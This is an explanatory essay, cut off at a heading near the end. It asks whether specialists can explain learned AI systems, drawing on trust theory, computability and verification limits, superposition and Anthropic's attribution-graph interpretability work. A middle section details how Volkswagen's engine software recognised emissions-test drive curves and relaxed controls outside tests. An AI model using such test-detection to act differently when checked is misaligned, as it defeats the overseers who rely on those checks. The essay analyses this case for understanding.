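# Can AI specialists explain everything AI systems do, and would more technical competence solve the trust problem?

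## What is the trust problem, and why might more competent users seem to solve it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now used in decisions about loans, job applications, medical treatment and parole. The trust problem is that most people who use these systems, or are affected by their results, must decide whether to rely on a result without knowing how it was produced. One proposed remedy is to teach users more about the technology so that they know when to rely on it. How well this can work depends partly on how much of a system's behaviour the people who build and study such systems can explain.

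A woman applies for a bank loan, and a loan officer enters her income, debts and employment history into a scoring system, which gives her a low score. The officer can follow the score or overrule it. If the officer refuses the loan, the applicant can accept the decision, contest it, or change something and apply again. Neither of them wrote the software, but they might be justified in relying on the score if the system has a good track record, if they can check a reason for the score, or if someone who has examined the system vouches for it.

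The loan officer and the applicant are in different positions, though. In *Building Bridges for Better Machines* (2023), a doctoral thesis in philosophy from Saarland University, Speith counts loan officers, doctors, judges and personnel managers among the typical users of AI systems. He counts credit applicants among the "affected parties", who may never use the system themselves. They want to know how to get a better result next time, or whether the decision was correct. A proposal to educate users reaches the officer directly, but it is less clear that it reaches the applicant.

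### Trust and what would justify it

In *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Chen (2021) treats trust as a relation with four terms, in which a person A trusts B to perform an action φ that serves a goal G. The loan officer trusts the scoring system to estimate the chance of repayment, with the goal of lending to people who will repay. Specifying φ and G is useful because people rarely trust a system in everything it does. The officer might rely on the score for salaried applicants but ignore it for a farmer whose income arrives once a year.

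On the simplest account Chen discusses, A trusts B to degree m when A is willing to risk using B because A expects B to perform φ with probability m, and m reaches some threshold n. An officer who requires nine correct scores in ten, and believes the system delivers more, trusts it in this sense. Critics reply that this is only reliance. They argue that machines cannot be trusted in the way people can, because we feel betrayed when a friend lets us down but only disappointed when a computer loses a document. Chen thinks this view is harder to defend now that people are so exposed to AI systems, for example through flawed credit decisions. He also grants that exposure cannot be the full explanation, since people are exposed to tornadoes but do not resent them.

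For the loan, it is enough to define trust as a person's willingness to depend on a system when mistakes would harm them. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025), which deals only with trust between persons, also links trust to the risk of harm, since sickness forces patients to depend on doctors. Speith uses the word a little differently. For him, someone who *trusts* a system believes without proof that it works, someone with *confidence* in it has found some assurance that it works, and someone who merely *relies* on it needs no belief either way.

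Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system that justify depending on it, whereas trust is a state of the person. In Hermanns and Steffen's *Let's Talk AI with Holger Hermanns* (2025), Holger Hermanns, a computer scientist at Saarland University, describes trust as apparently "a chiefly subjective notion". A bank's staff may trust a worthless scoring system because its screens look professional, or reject a good one because a newspaper story frightened them. It is not fully settled which properties make a system trustworthy. Speith complains that the concept remains vague, and notes that the European Commission's expert group on AI offered three characteristics (lawful, ethical, robust) instead of a general definition. For a scoring system, these would mean something like obeying lending law, treating applicants fairly, and giving similar scores to similar applications.

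The goal is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is. Suppose the scoring system is right about 95 in 100 salaried applicants and 70 in 100 self-employed ones. An officer with calibrated trust relies on the score for most salaried applicants and reviews the files of the others. An officer who knows only the average figure will trust the system too little for salaried applicants and too much for self-employed ones. Speith observes that users who trust a system too little keep monitoring it or interfering with it, and so lose the benefit of having it. Users who trust it too much become over-reliant, which means they stop questioning the system and accept its output when it is wrong.

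### Learned systems and three kinds of opacity

A bank could build its scoring system out of rules. A programmer might write that the system must refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income, and anyone who can read could then dispute the rule. A learned system works differently. Its behaviour comes from numbers that a training procedure adjusts on data, and these numbers are the weights. In the simplest case the system multiplies each fact about the applicant, $x_1$ to $x_n$, by its own weight and adds up the results:

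$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

The developers start with arbitrary weights and a file of old loans, each marked with whether the borrower repaid. The training program scores an old loan, compares the score with what happened, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for the whole file many times. The developers choose the data, the form of the sum and the measure of error, but nobody chooses the final weights.

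This hardly matters with ten weights, because a patient officer could read them and see that debt counts heavily and age of account counts a little. But a neural network passes the results of many such sums through a simple non-linear function and feeds them into further sums, layer after layer, and the largest networks have many billions of weights. A single weight deep inside such a network doesn't correspond to any fact about the applicant.

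A system is opaque to a person who cannot trace its outputs to understandable reasons or causes. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity, and the distinction shows what teaching can and cannot do.

The plainest kind of opacity is secrecy. A company or a state hides how a system works to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. A second kind is technical illiteracy. The code and the mathematics may be open to everyone, but most people lack the specialist skill to read them. The third kind comes from a mismatch between how learned systems arrive at their outputs, by optimising over a very large number of dimensions at once, and how people reason, with a few concepts at a time. Burrell illustrated this with a small network that reads handwritten digits. A person asked how she tells a 3 from an 8 will talk about loops and gaps, but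 the network does not divide the task into parts like these.

Education removes technical illiteracy, but not secrecy. Suppose the refused applicant has a doctorate in machine learning. She knows a great deal about scoring systems in general but nothing about the weights in this one, because the bank will not show them to her. Education does not remove the mismatch either. If the bank gave her every weight, she would have a complete description of the calculation but might still be unable to explain, in terms that she or a judge could use, why the result went against her. An ordinary user's education would help only indirectly. An educated public may well press harder for disclosure, and some of today's students may well invent better tools for reading networks, but the disclosure would come from a law or a policy, and the tools from research.

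### The competence proposal

None of this makes the proposal to educate users a foolish one, and it deserves its best statement:

1. People distrust good AI systems, and trust bad ones, because they do not know how the systems work.
2. Teaching can remove that ignorance.
3. People who have learned how the systems work can account for what the systems do.
4. So the way to bring about well-placed trust is to teach the users.

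Each premise has some support. Speith describes a mechanism that would make premise 1 true of misplaced trust. A person who understands little about a system is unlikely to know the conditions under which it fails, such as noisy data or an unfamiliar environment, and so trusts it where they should not. Someone who understands more can anticipate those conditions and may trust the system less as a result. Speith counts this as a gain, and a defender of the proposal should agree, since the aim was never to make people trust AI more. Whether knowledge has this effect on actual people is a question for experiments. Premise 2 looks like common sense, since people learn to drive, keep accounts and read X-rays. Premise 3 also looks safe. People designed these systems, so it seems that the designers must know what the systems do, and that a student who learned what the designers know would know it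 too.

One might also hope that more technical competence would let users take responsibility for decisions they make with AI. Speith imagines a personnel manager, Herbert, who receives only a recommendation to keep or drop each job applicant. If Herbert follows the recommendation, he merely executes an algorithm's decision and might as well be dismissed. If he departs from it, he has no good reason to, because he does not know what the recommendation was based on. Speith concludes that Herbert needs the reasons for each recommendation. The example supports this, because a degree in computer science would not give Herbert those reasons if he still received only the recommendation.

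Much of the philosophical work on the subject reflects that difference and looks for the remedy in the system more than in the user. In *From Machine Ethics to Machine Explainability and Back*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2018) paired the design of morally constrained machines with the design of machines that can give people explanations. In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019), they argued that even a perfectly behaved system would not earn justified trust unless different groups of people could understand the reasons for its decisions. Changing the system does not rule out training the user, since an explanation needs a recipient who can follow it. Speith doubts that people without a background in machine learning grasp the deeper meaning of a saliency map (a picture that highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a network). But he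 adds that some of these maps are very hard to interpret even for experts, which counts against the hope that training would close the gap.

An older debate about "computer literacy" raises a further worry about whether responsibility should fall on users or manufacturers. Times Higher Education's *Computers are best when hidden* compares computers with cars. While drivers believed the manufacturers' claim that bad driving caused accidents, they would have paid to become "car literate". Then Ralph Nader's campaign turned attention to bad design, and cars became safer. The article also reports typing 1 + 25% into three Casio calculators and getting 1.25, 1.3333333 and 104. Training users would not have fixed the calculators. The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than the article draws, since people still need driving lessons even though cars are safer. But it does show how calling for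 more competent users can excuse the makers of a poor product.

### Two replies

Two replies go to the structure of the argument, and they strike at different places.

The specialist reply is that premise 3 is false. AI specialists, meaning the computer scientists and machine-learning researchers who build or study AI systems, often cannot explain the full behaviour of those systems, especially when the systems are produced by machine learning. A course can at best teach users what specialists already understand, so it cannot enable them to explain a system that specialists cannot.

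Baum and colleagues say something close to this premise about complex systems when they cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars kept pollution down under test conditions and let it rise on the road. They think the scandal made it obvious that the behaviour of such systems can be very hard to comprehend "even for experts". This is weaker evidence for the specialist reply than it looks, because the software was ordinary code written by engineers, and some people inside the company knew what it did. Outside experts had trouble because the company kept it secret. The reply needs cases in which the builders themselves, with full access to their system, cannot say what it will do or why. In Hermanns and Steffen, Hermanns makes the broader claim that opportunities for software have exploded while the human capacity to understand and control it has undergone an "implosion",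 but that is a diagnosis and would need evidence of its own.

A defender of the proposal can reply that nobody needs to understand a system's *full* behaviour. Doctors reasonably prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts on the body. This is a fair point, so the fact that specialists do not know everything is not enough to refute the proposal. But the example also weakens the defender's case, because the prescriptions were justified by a record of what aspirin did for patients, and nobody had to learn pharmacology to benefit from that record. If the same kind of evidence can justify depending on AI systems, then someone has to test the systems and keep the records, and teaching users becomes a smaller part of the answer.

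The division-of-labour reply challenges premise 2 and the step from the premises to the conclusion, but not premise 3. Premise 2 is true if it means that any given person could learn how AI systems work. But the conclusion requires everyone who has to depend on these systems to learn enough to explain them, and to keep learning as the systems change. A society also needs people trained in medicine, law, teaching and other occupations, and that training already takes years. Speith mentions a neural network that uses a year of a patient's recorded vital parameters to predict whether the patient will die within the next three to twelve months, so that doctors can consider palliative care. Whether a particular patient should begin palliative care is a question about illness and about what the patient wants, and a hospital would have nobody to answer it if its doctors all became machine-learning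 researchers.

The division of labour applies even to work that seems to belong to computer science. *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems* (Langer, Baum and colleagues, 2021) gives a rationale for involving several disciplines in checking whether a system is explainable, and one of its six authors works for a firm of legal consultants.

The defender will probably fall back on AI literacy, a general knowledge of what AI systems do, how they fail and how to use them, which takes far less than specialist training. A doctor can learn what a false-positive rate is without becoming a statistician, so this answers most of the division-of-labour reply. But it makes premise 3 harder to defend, because if years of study do not enable a specialist to account for a system, a few days will not enable a doctor to. A society cannot give everyone enough teaching to make premise 3 plausible, and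 the premise is much less plausible with the amount that everyone could have. A more modest claim might survive, that some teaching improves people's reliance on AI without enabling them to account for it. Alternatively, users could rely on what specialists tell them, which shifts the problem to whether the specialists' word is reliable.

### Four ways to account for a system

Much now hangs on the words "account for" in premise 3, and they cover at least four different achievements. In the case of the refused loan these are:

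1. describing how the developers built the system: which old loans they used, what measure of error the training reduced, how many weights there are;
2. giving the cause of one output: what it was in this application that, with these weights, led to this low score;
3. predicting outputs on new inputs: what the system will do with applications it has not yet scored, including strange ones;
4. justifying an output as correct or permissible: showing that the applicant would probably have defaulted, or that the law and ordinary fairness allow a refusal on these grounds.

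A system could be designed to combine several of these. Baum and colleagues sketch a hospital robot that receives requests from three patients without knowing how urgent each one is. For every task that a request might involve, the robot's program constructs an argument from a moral principle to an action. It weights each argument by the probability of the task and the importance of the principle, adds up the weights for each action, and selects the action with the highest total. The program stores the arguments. Because they produced the decision, a person who reads them can learn what caused it, work out what the robot would do in a similar case, and see the reasons offered to justify it.

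A learned system leaves no such record. Baum and colleagues suggest that one might reconstruct the arguments afterwards from the outside, but they acknowledge that the result could be a rationalisation that misses the true reasons. A faithful explanation names what actually produced the output. Speith makes this a condition of any good explanation, allowing simplification but not outright lies. The loan officer could go through the refused application by hand, find that the applicant is deep in debt, and conclude that the refusal was right. She might be correct, but she would have justified the output without learning what caused it, which could have been the applicant's postcode.

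Knowing what caused an output can also show that nobody should act on it. In a case that Speith takes from the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues, a system predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. The data showed fewer deaths among them because hospitals knew they were in danger and watched them more closely. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed urgent treatment would have given these high-risk patients low priority.

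Sometimes one cannot judge an output without knowing its cause. Speith imagines two hiring systems that both rank an applicant called April last, one because she has the weakest qualifications and the other because she is Black and a woman. Only the first ranking is permissible, although the two are identical. He concludes that statistical checks on a system are not enough and that each individual decision has to be open to assessment. This requirement may be too demanding for trivial decisions, but it is hard to reject for decisions about jobs and loans. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that when a human decision-maker and an AI system disagree, the human needs an explanation in terms of reasons. A list of causes that nobody could weigh as reasons would not tell her whether to defer to the system.

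Prediction is also separable from the other three. An officer who has watched the scoring system for years may be able to predict most of its refusals without knowing what causes them. A specialist may find the exact cause of one strange score and still fail to predict the next.

Premise 3 therefore contains four claims, which are not equally plausible. The claim about construction is the most plausible, at least for specialists with access to the developers' records, and it is also the easiest to teach. But it is of little use to the woman at the bank. She needs the cause of her score and a prediction of how it would change to find out how to get a better result next time, and she needs a justification to find out whether the refusal was right.

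## Why does building a system not mean knowing everything it does?

A developer can know exactly how she built a program and still not know everything it will do. This was true long before machine learning. For example, a beginner could write a program in an afternoon that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. The program repeats this with each result until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it produces 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. In the 1930s, the mathematician Lothar Collatz asked whether this procedure stops for every starting number. Mathematicians understood every step of the procedure, but for more than eighty years they could neither prove that it always stops nor find a number from which it runs forever.

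### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no automatic analysis tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. A behavioural property concerns which outputs a program gives for which inputs. "Refuses at least one loan application" is a behavioural property, but "has fewer than a thousand lines" is not, because it concerns only the program's text.

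The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a bank had a perfect tool for detecting programs that refuse at least one application. Someone who wanted to know whether a program A stops on an input *a* could write a new program that, whatever application it receives, first runs A on *a* and then prints "refused". The new program refuses everyone if A stops, but refuses nobody if A runs forever, because it never gets to print anything. The bank's tool would therefore reveal whether A stops, which Turing had shown no procedure can do in every case. With small changes, the same construction works for any other behavioural property.

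The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular ones. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "approved" clearly refuses nobody. A tool can also be correct whenever it gives an answer, if it is allowed to say "cannot tell" in some cases. Much harder proofs are possible too. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a machine-checked proof that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code, meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program ought to do. The proof required that specification and years of specialist work.

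The theorem also does not apply directly to a simple neural network, which carries out a fixed number of calculations and then stops. A procedure could in principle answer questions about such a network by checking every case, but there may be far too many cases to check.

### The Volkswagen software

For software in daily use, a more practical question is how much effort experts need to find out what a particular program does. Baum and colleagues cited the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case that was hard even for experts, but researchers have since reconstructed the software in enough detail to check what it did.

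In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of circumventing its emissions tests. During a test, a fixture holds the car in place while its wheels turn, and the car follows a prescribed speed from moment to moment, for 1,877 seconds and 17.77 kilometres in the American city test. The prescribed speeds are public, so a manufacturer can write software that checks whether a drive matches them.

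Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, traced the comparison to a block of logic in the engine control unit, a small computer made by Bosch. The block was misleadingly named "customer-specific acoustic condition". If temperatures and air pressure were within wide limits when the engine started, the unit went into a low-emission test mode. In versions from 2007 onwards, it then compared the distance driven so far with stored pairs of curves, at first five and later seven. Each pair gave a lower and an upper limit on the distance for every moment of a drive. Once the car had strayed outside every pair at least once, the drive could not be one of the stored tests, so the unit relaxed the emission controls. Some cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

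Much of the difficulty came from secrecy. Bosch had documents that diagrammed the acoustic condition and named every variable, but it did not make them public. The engineers who wrote them did not need to investigate, but the researchers had to get the documents from websites where car enthusiasts trade files for modifying engines, and then check the key parts against the code. With the documents, the researchers could state the exact conditions for test mode, down to a minimum air pressure of 795 hectopascals.

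Besides secrecy, the size of the software was an obstacle. An expensive car can contain more than 70 control units and 100 million lines of code. In 2005 the acoustic condition affected one or two subsystems of the engine control unit, and by 2009 it affected ten. Responsibility was also divided. Bosch wrote the code and the car makers set the constants in it, so whether a given car cheated depended on the car maker's settings. In six versions of the software for the Amarok pick-up, the check was present but switched off.

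Contag and colleagues wrote a tool that searches for the characteristic pairs of curves, and it flagged 406 of 926 versions of the software. For some of the stored curves, they never found a matching test. Their tool also looks for only one way of cheating. When they examined the software of a Fiat 500X, they found no sign of Volkswagen's curves, but they found a timer that made one emission-control process run less often after 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as the standard tests last. Programmers can produce the same behaviour with very different code, so a search for one pattern cannot rule out cheating. Testing the car from outside cannot rule it out either. "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore," Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, said in a UC San Diego news release.

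So the case supports Baum and colleagues only in part. The investigation was necessary because of secrecy, though complexity slowed it down. Once the researchers had the documents, they could explain the acoustic condition, because engineers had designed it for a purpose and drawn a diagram of it. Nobody would have drawn such a diagram for a learned system, so outsiders wouldn't get one even if a company published every weight.

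### Early statements that makers may not understand their machines

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted his definition of a machine to include one whose constructors could not satisfactorily describe how it worked because their method was "largely experimental". He also reported that machines often surprised him, which he put down partly to his own hurried calculations. But he thought that people who denied machines could surprise anyone were wrongly assuming that a mind learns all the consequences of a fact at the moment it learns the fact. People make the same mistake when they assume that whoever has a system's code or weights must know what the system will do.

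Turing set up a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to a number they had not tried. Turing could read the program himself, so the example shows how little outsiders may learn about even a tiny program by watching it. He went further when he discussed learning machines, expecting that the teacher of such a machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

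Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described another reason people may not understand the systems they build in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Teams build large programs over many years, and by the time a program comes into use, many of the original programmers have left. No single person or small group then understands how the whole program works, although an organisation may already be unable to do without it.

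In the programs Weizenbaum had in mind, somebody understood each part when they wrote it, so better notes might have let their successors understand it too. Better record-keeping wouldn't solve the problem for learned systems, because nobody ever understood the parts.

### What learning adds

Developers write only a small part of a language model, a learned system that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a public teaching project, defines and trains a small language model with about 600 lines of code, on top of standard software libraries. Training sets the values of the model's 124 million weights. A competent programmer can read the 600 lines in an evening, but they contain nothing about grammar, France or arithmetic.

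The central step of the training code is the one that adjusted the weights of the loan-scoring system. In symbols, it is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

$w$ stands for all the weights, and $L(w)$ for the system's average error on the training examples with those weights. $\nabla L(w)$ gives, for each weight, how fast the error would grow if that weight increased slightly. Subtracting it reduces the error, and the small number $\eta$ controls how far the weights move. Each step usually uses only a small batch of examples.

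Developers understand this procedure. They can say that a particular weight changed at a particular step because the change reduced the error on the examples used at that step. This explains how the weight got its value, but not what the weight does, in combination with millions of others, when the finished system answers a question.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, contrasts such systems with ordinary software, where a video game character speaks a line because somebody programmed it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he quotes his colleague Chris Olah's remark that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the conditions but not the resulting structure, much as a gardener chooses a plant's species, water and trellis but not its exact shape. Amodei has a stake in this argument because his company invests in interpretability,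 the research that tries to explain a system's behaviour from its internal workings. But admitting that he does not understand his own product is unlikely to help sell it. He overstates his case only when he calls this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", as the example of aspirin shows.

Even a small learned system can classify things on grounds that no person would recognise as reasons. Besides the handwriting network, Burrell discussed a spam filter that treats an email as a collection of words, regardless of their order. A person who gets an email from a stranger wanting help to move a fortune out of Nigeria recognises the scam by its story. The filter has no representation of the story. It has only a weight for each word in its vocabulary, and it marks an email as spam if the weights of the words in it add up to a high enough total. Anyone can print out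 the weights and add them up to see what caused the result, but the total isn't a reason that a person would give for calling the email a fraud.

It is often unclear what even a single neuron in a large network represents. Each neuron computes one of the network's weighted sums. Amodei reports that Anthropic's researchers found some neurons in language models that matched a word or concept, but that the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of many. They call this superposition, and it allows a network to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

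A small example shows how that is possible. Suppose that two numbers inside a loan-scoring network have to represent three facts, of which usually at most one is true of an applicant. Training might arrive at this code:

| Fact about the applicant | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Bankrupt in the past | 1 | 0 |
| Works as a farmer | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Recently moved from abroad | −0.5 | −0.87 |

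A later part of the network can detect farmers by multiplying the first number by −0.5 and the second by 0.87, then adding the results. The total is about 1 for a farmer and about −0.5 for either of the other two facts. The network can therefore use all three facts. But someone who examines only the first number will find that it changes with all three, so it doesn't stand for any one of them. The code also fails in rare cases. If a farmer has been bankrupt and recently moved from abroad, both numbers are zero, just as they are for an applicant for whom none of the facts is true. Real networks have the same problem with thousands of numbers at a time, and researchers have no table showing what the numbers represent.

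Learned systems also lack the kind of specification that made the proof about seL4 possible by giving Klein and colleagues something to compare the code with. Nobody can write a comparable specification of what makes a pattern of ink a 3, which is largely why developers use learning for the task. Instead, they have a list of examples, which gives the correct output only for the inputs it contains. For every other input, the developers hope that the system will do what they intended.

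### Two models with perfect scores

Underspecification occurs when several models fit the data equally well but behave differently on other data. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 old loans with two facts about each borrower. The first, $x_1$, is 1 if the borrower had a steady income and 0 if not. The second, $x_2$, is 1 if the borrower lived north of the river and 0 if south. In these records, the borrowers with a steady income all lived in the north and repaid, and those without one all lived in the south and defaulted. The bank wants a score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ that is 1 for people who will repay and 0 for people who won't, and it approves anyone who scores above 0.5.

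Model A has the weights $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, so it relies only on income. Model B has $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$, so it relies only on the address.

| Applicant | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Model A | Model B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old loan, steady income, north | 1 | 1 | approve | approve | repaid |
| Old loan, no steady income, south | 0 | 0 | refuse | refuse | defaulted |
| New applicant, steady income, south | 1 | 0 | approve | refuse | unknown |

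Both models are right about all the old loans. If the bank had set aside 200 of them as a test, both models would have passed that too, because those 200, like the rest, include no applicant who has a steady income and lives in the south. The models disagree about the first such applicant.

Training cannot favour the sensible model, because $x_1$ equals $x_2$ in every old loan. Each training step therefore changes $w_1$ and $w_2$ by the same amount, which pushes their sum towards 1 but leaves the difference between them unchanged. If the weights start at 0.9 and −0.1, each rises by 0.1 and the result is Model A. If they start at −0.1 and 0.9, the result is Model B. Developers usually set the starting weights at random, so in this example whether the new applicant gets her loan depends on chance.

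Something similar happens in practice. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, trained image classifiers that differed only in such random choices. The classifiers scored about the same on the usual test, but their scores diverged on altered images, such as pixelated ones.

In a model with two weights, a developer would notice the problem at a glance. She could then look for southern borrowers with steady incomes and add them to the data. But she would have to suspect that the two features might not always occur together. She can at least go through the fields on a loan form, but a photograph or a page of text has no such list, and the model may rely on a feature that no person would think of.

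### The scale of the largest systems

The size of modern systems makes inspection by eye hopeless. Suppose that a model has a trillion weights, which is a realistic number for the largest ones. A person who read one weight every second, without sleeping, would need

$$\frac{10^{12}}{60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365.25} \approx 31{,}700 \text{ years.}$$

A computer can read a model's trillion numbers far faster than a person can, but a list of those numbers doesn't help anyone understand the model. The computer would still have to turn them into something that does.

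Testing every input is even less feasible. Suppose that a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and consider only prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two of text. The number of different prompts is

$$50{,}000^{1{,}000} \approx 10^{4{,}699}.$$

If eight billion people had each tested a billion prompts a second since the beginning of the universe, they would have tested fewer than $10^{37}$. Nearly all possible prompts are gibberish that nobody will ever type, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, $10^{1{,}000}$ prompts would remain. Some people also type gibberish on purpose to cause trouble.

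Developers can still test a sample of prompts and estimate how often the model fails on similar ones. But the estimate is little help with rare kinds of prompts missing from the sample, as with the bank's 200 test loans.

### How hard it is to prove things about networks

A proof can cover all inputs without trying them one by one, just as algebra covers all numbers. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, investigated how far this works for networks whose neurons apply a very simple function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU. It leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative number with 0. As a running example they use a tiny network with one input and two hidden neurons, which computes

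$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

This always equals $x$. If $x$ is positive, the first term is $x$ and the second is 0. If $x$ is negative, the first term is 0 and the second is $-x$, and subtracting $-x$ gives $x$. If $x$ is 0, both terms are 0.

Within each case the network is a linear formula, and efficient methods for such formulas have existed for decades, but the number of cases can be enormous. Every ReLU neuron is either on or off, so a network with $n$ of them can have up to $2^n$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a proposed counterexample, such as an input that makes the network misbehave, can be checked quickly. But a method that always quickly found a counterexample, or showed that none exists, would also solve thousands of other problems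 for which few computer scientists expect a quick method.

Yet the same researchers proved useful things about real networks. Their algorithm temporarily lets a neuron's input and output disagree and repairs the disagreements as it goes. It considers the neuron's on and off cases separately only when the repairs don't settle the matter, rather than splitting every neuron this way at the start. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which uses the method for image-processing networks, notes that such splits are often unnecessary. Katz and colleagues applied their algorithm to 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 ReLU neurons. They proved, for example, that a network would always advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft was far enough away, and would never do so if it was close and on a collision course.

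Later tools can handle larger networks, but they can only prove properties stated as precise conditions on numbers. The engineers could define "far enough away" this way, and the bank could prove that its score never falls when an applicant's income rises. No tool could prove that the score is never unfair until someone had defined "unfair" just as precisely, and people disagree about how to do that.

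Explaining why a network does something is a different problem from proving what it does. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the problem of explanation in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. A circuit, in their terms, is a subset of a network's neurons, and it is sufficient for an output if it still gives that output when all the other neurons are removed. The whole network is trivially sufficient but doesn't help as an explanation, so researchers look for small circuits.

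For a single input, deciding whether there is a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still, since even checking a proposed circuit means considering all inputs. In the loan example, the first problem is to find neurons that suffice for one refusal, and the second is to find a small circuit that can stand in for the whole scoring system. Restricting the number of layers does not remove the difficulty. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of efficient approximation, such as always finding a circuit that exceeds the smallest by no more than a fixed number of neurons.

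The applicant might ask which facts in her application were enough to guarantee the refusal, whatever the other facts had been. One of their results is that finding the smallest such set is hard in the same sense, even for a network with a single hidden layer.

A less demanding kind of circuit is easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues define it as one that reproduces the network's output for a given input and contains at least one known neuron whose removal changes that output. A researcher can find one by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the change meets the definition, and the last neuron removed is the known one. This takes at most as many runs as there are neurons. The circuit may still contain many neurons that contribute nothing, so she learns something true about the network but may not get a short explanation.

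These results concern the worst case. They show that no efficient method works for every possible network, not that specialists cannot understand the networks people actually use. A trained network might have regularities that make it much easier than the worst one of its size, as the aircraft networks did for verification. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to search for circuits using an amount of computation that grows roughly with the square of the number of locations examined inside the model. A method that fast is unlikely to always find the smallest circuit, but the circuits it finds might still be good enough.

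Adolfi and colleagues grant that real networks could be easier to interpret, and they think the hardness results should not stop people from trying. But they also think the evidence so far suggests that real networks are not easier, because current methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that match the network on the tested inputs but not on others. This evidence is weaker than their theorems, since the methods might fail either because real networks are hard to explain or because the methods are new and not very good.

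## How much of a model's behaviour can specialists explain afterwards?

Researchers can test whether real networks are easier to explain than the worst possible ones by trying to explain some. In 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model the company had released in October 2024. The team wanted to find what caused single outputs, such as the word the model used to complete a sentence. They were well placed to do this, since they worked for the developer and could read or change any number inside the model.

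### How researchers make an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model takes to get from one prompt to one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make one, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Haiku.

Because of superposition, most neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so a diagram of neurons would be unreadable. The researchers therefore train a second network, the replacement model, whose units are called features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as text about Texas.

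A language model has two main kinds of component. Attention moves information between positions in the text, for instance from the word "Dallas" to the end of the sentence. Between the attention steps, blocks of neurons process the information at each position. The replacement model keeps the attention but uses features instead of the neurons. Its training reduces the sum of two quantities:

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \times (\text{a penalty for active features})$$

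Here $y^{\ell}$ is the output of the neurons in layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the output of the features that replace them. The first quantity is small when the features reproduce the neurons' output. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that stays small when few features are active at once. Without it, the features could be as jumbled as the neurons. The largest replacement model for Haiku has 30 million features, but only about a hundred are active at any one token. The researchers label a feature by looking at text that activates it.

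For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in only 50 per cent of test cases, although the test left out tokens that were easy for the original to predict. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features missed, and fix the attention at its values in the original. These patches guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt, so the match is no evidence that it reaches the output in the same way.

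Once the attention is fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. If a feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, and its connection to a later feature $t$ has strength $w_{s \to t}$, then it contributes

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}.$$

Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" receives 5 from features for Texas, 3 from features for naming a capital, 1 from error nodes and −2 from everything else. Its total input is 7, and the Texas features contributed the most. A program calculates these contributions throughout the network. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the program removes the parts that barely affect the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which explain about 20 per cent less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections may remain, so the researchers group features with similar meanings by hand until the diagram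 fits on a page.

The explanation so far describes the copy. To test whether it also holds for the original model, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in that model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

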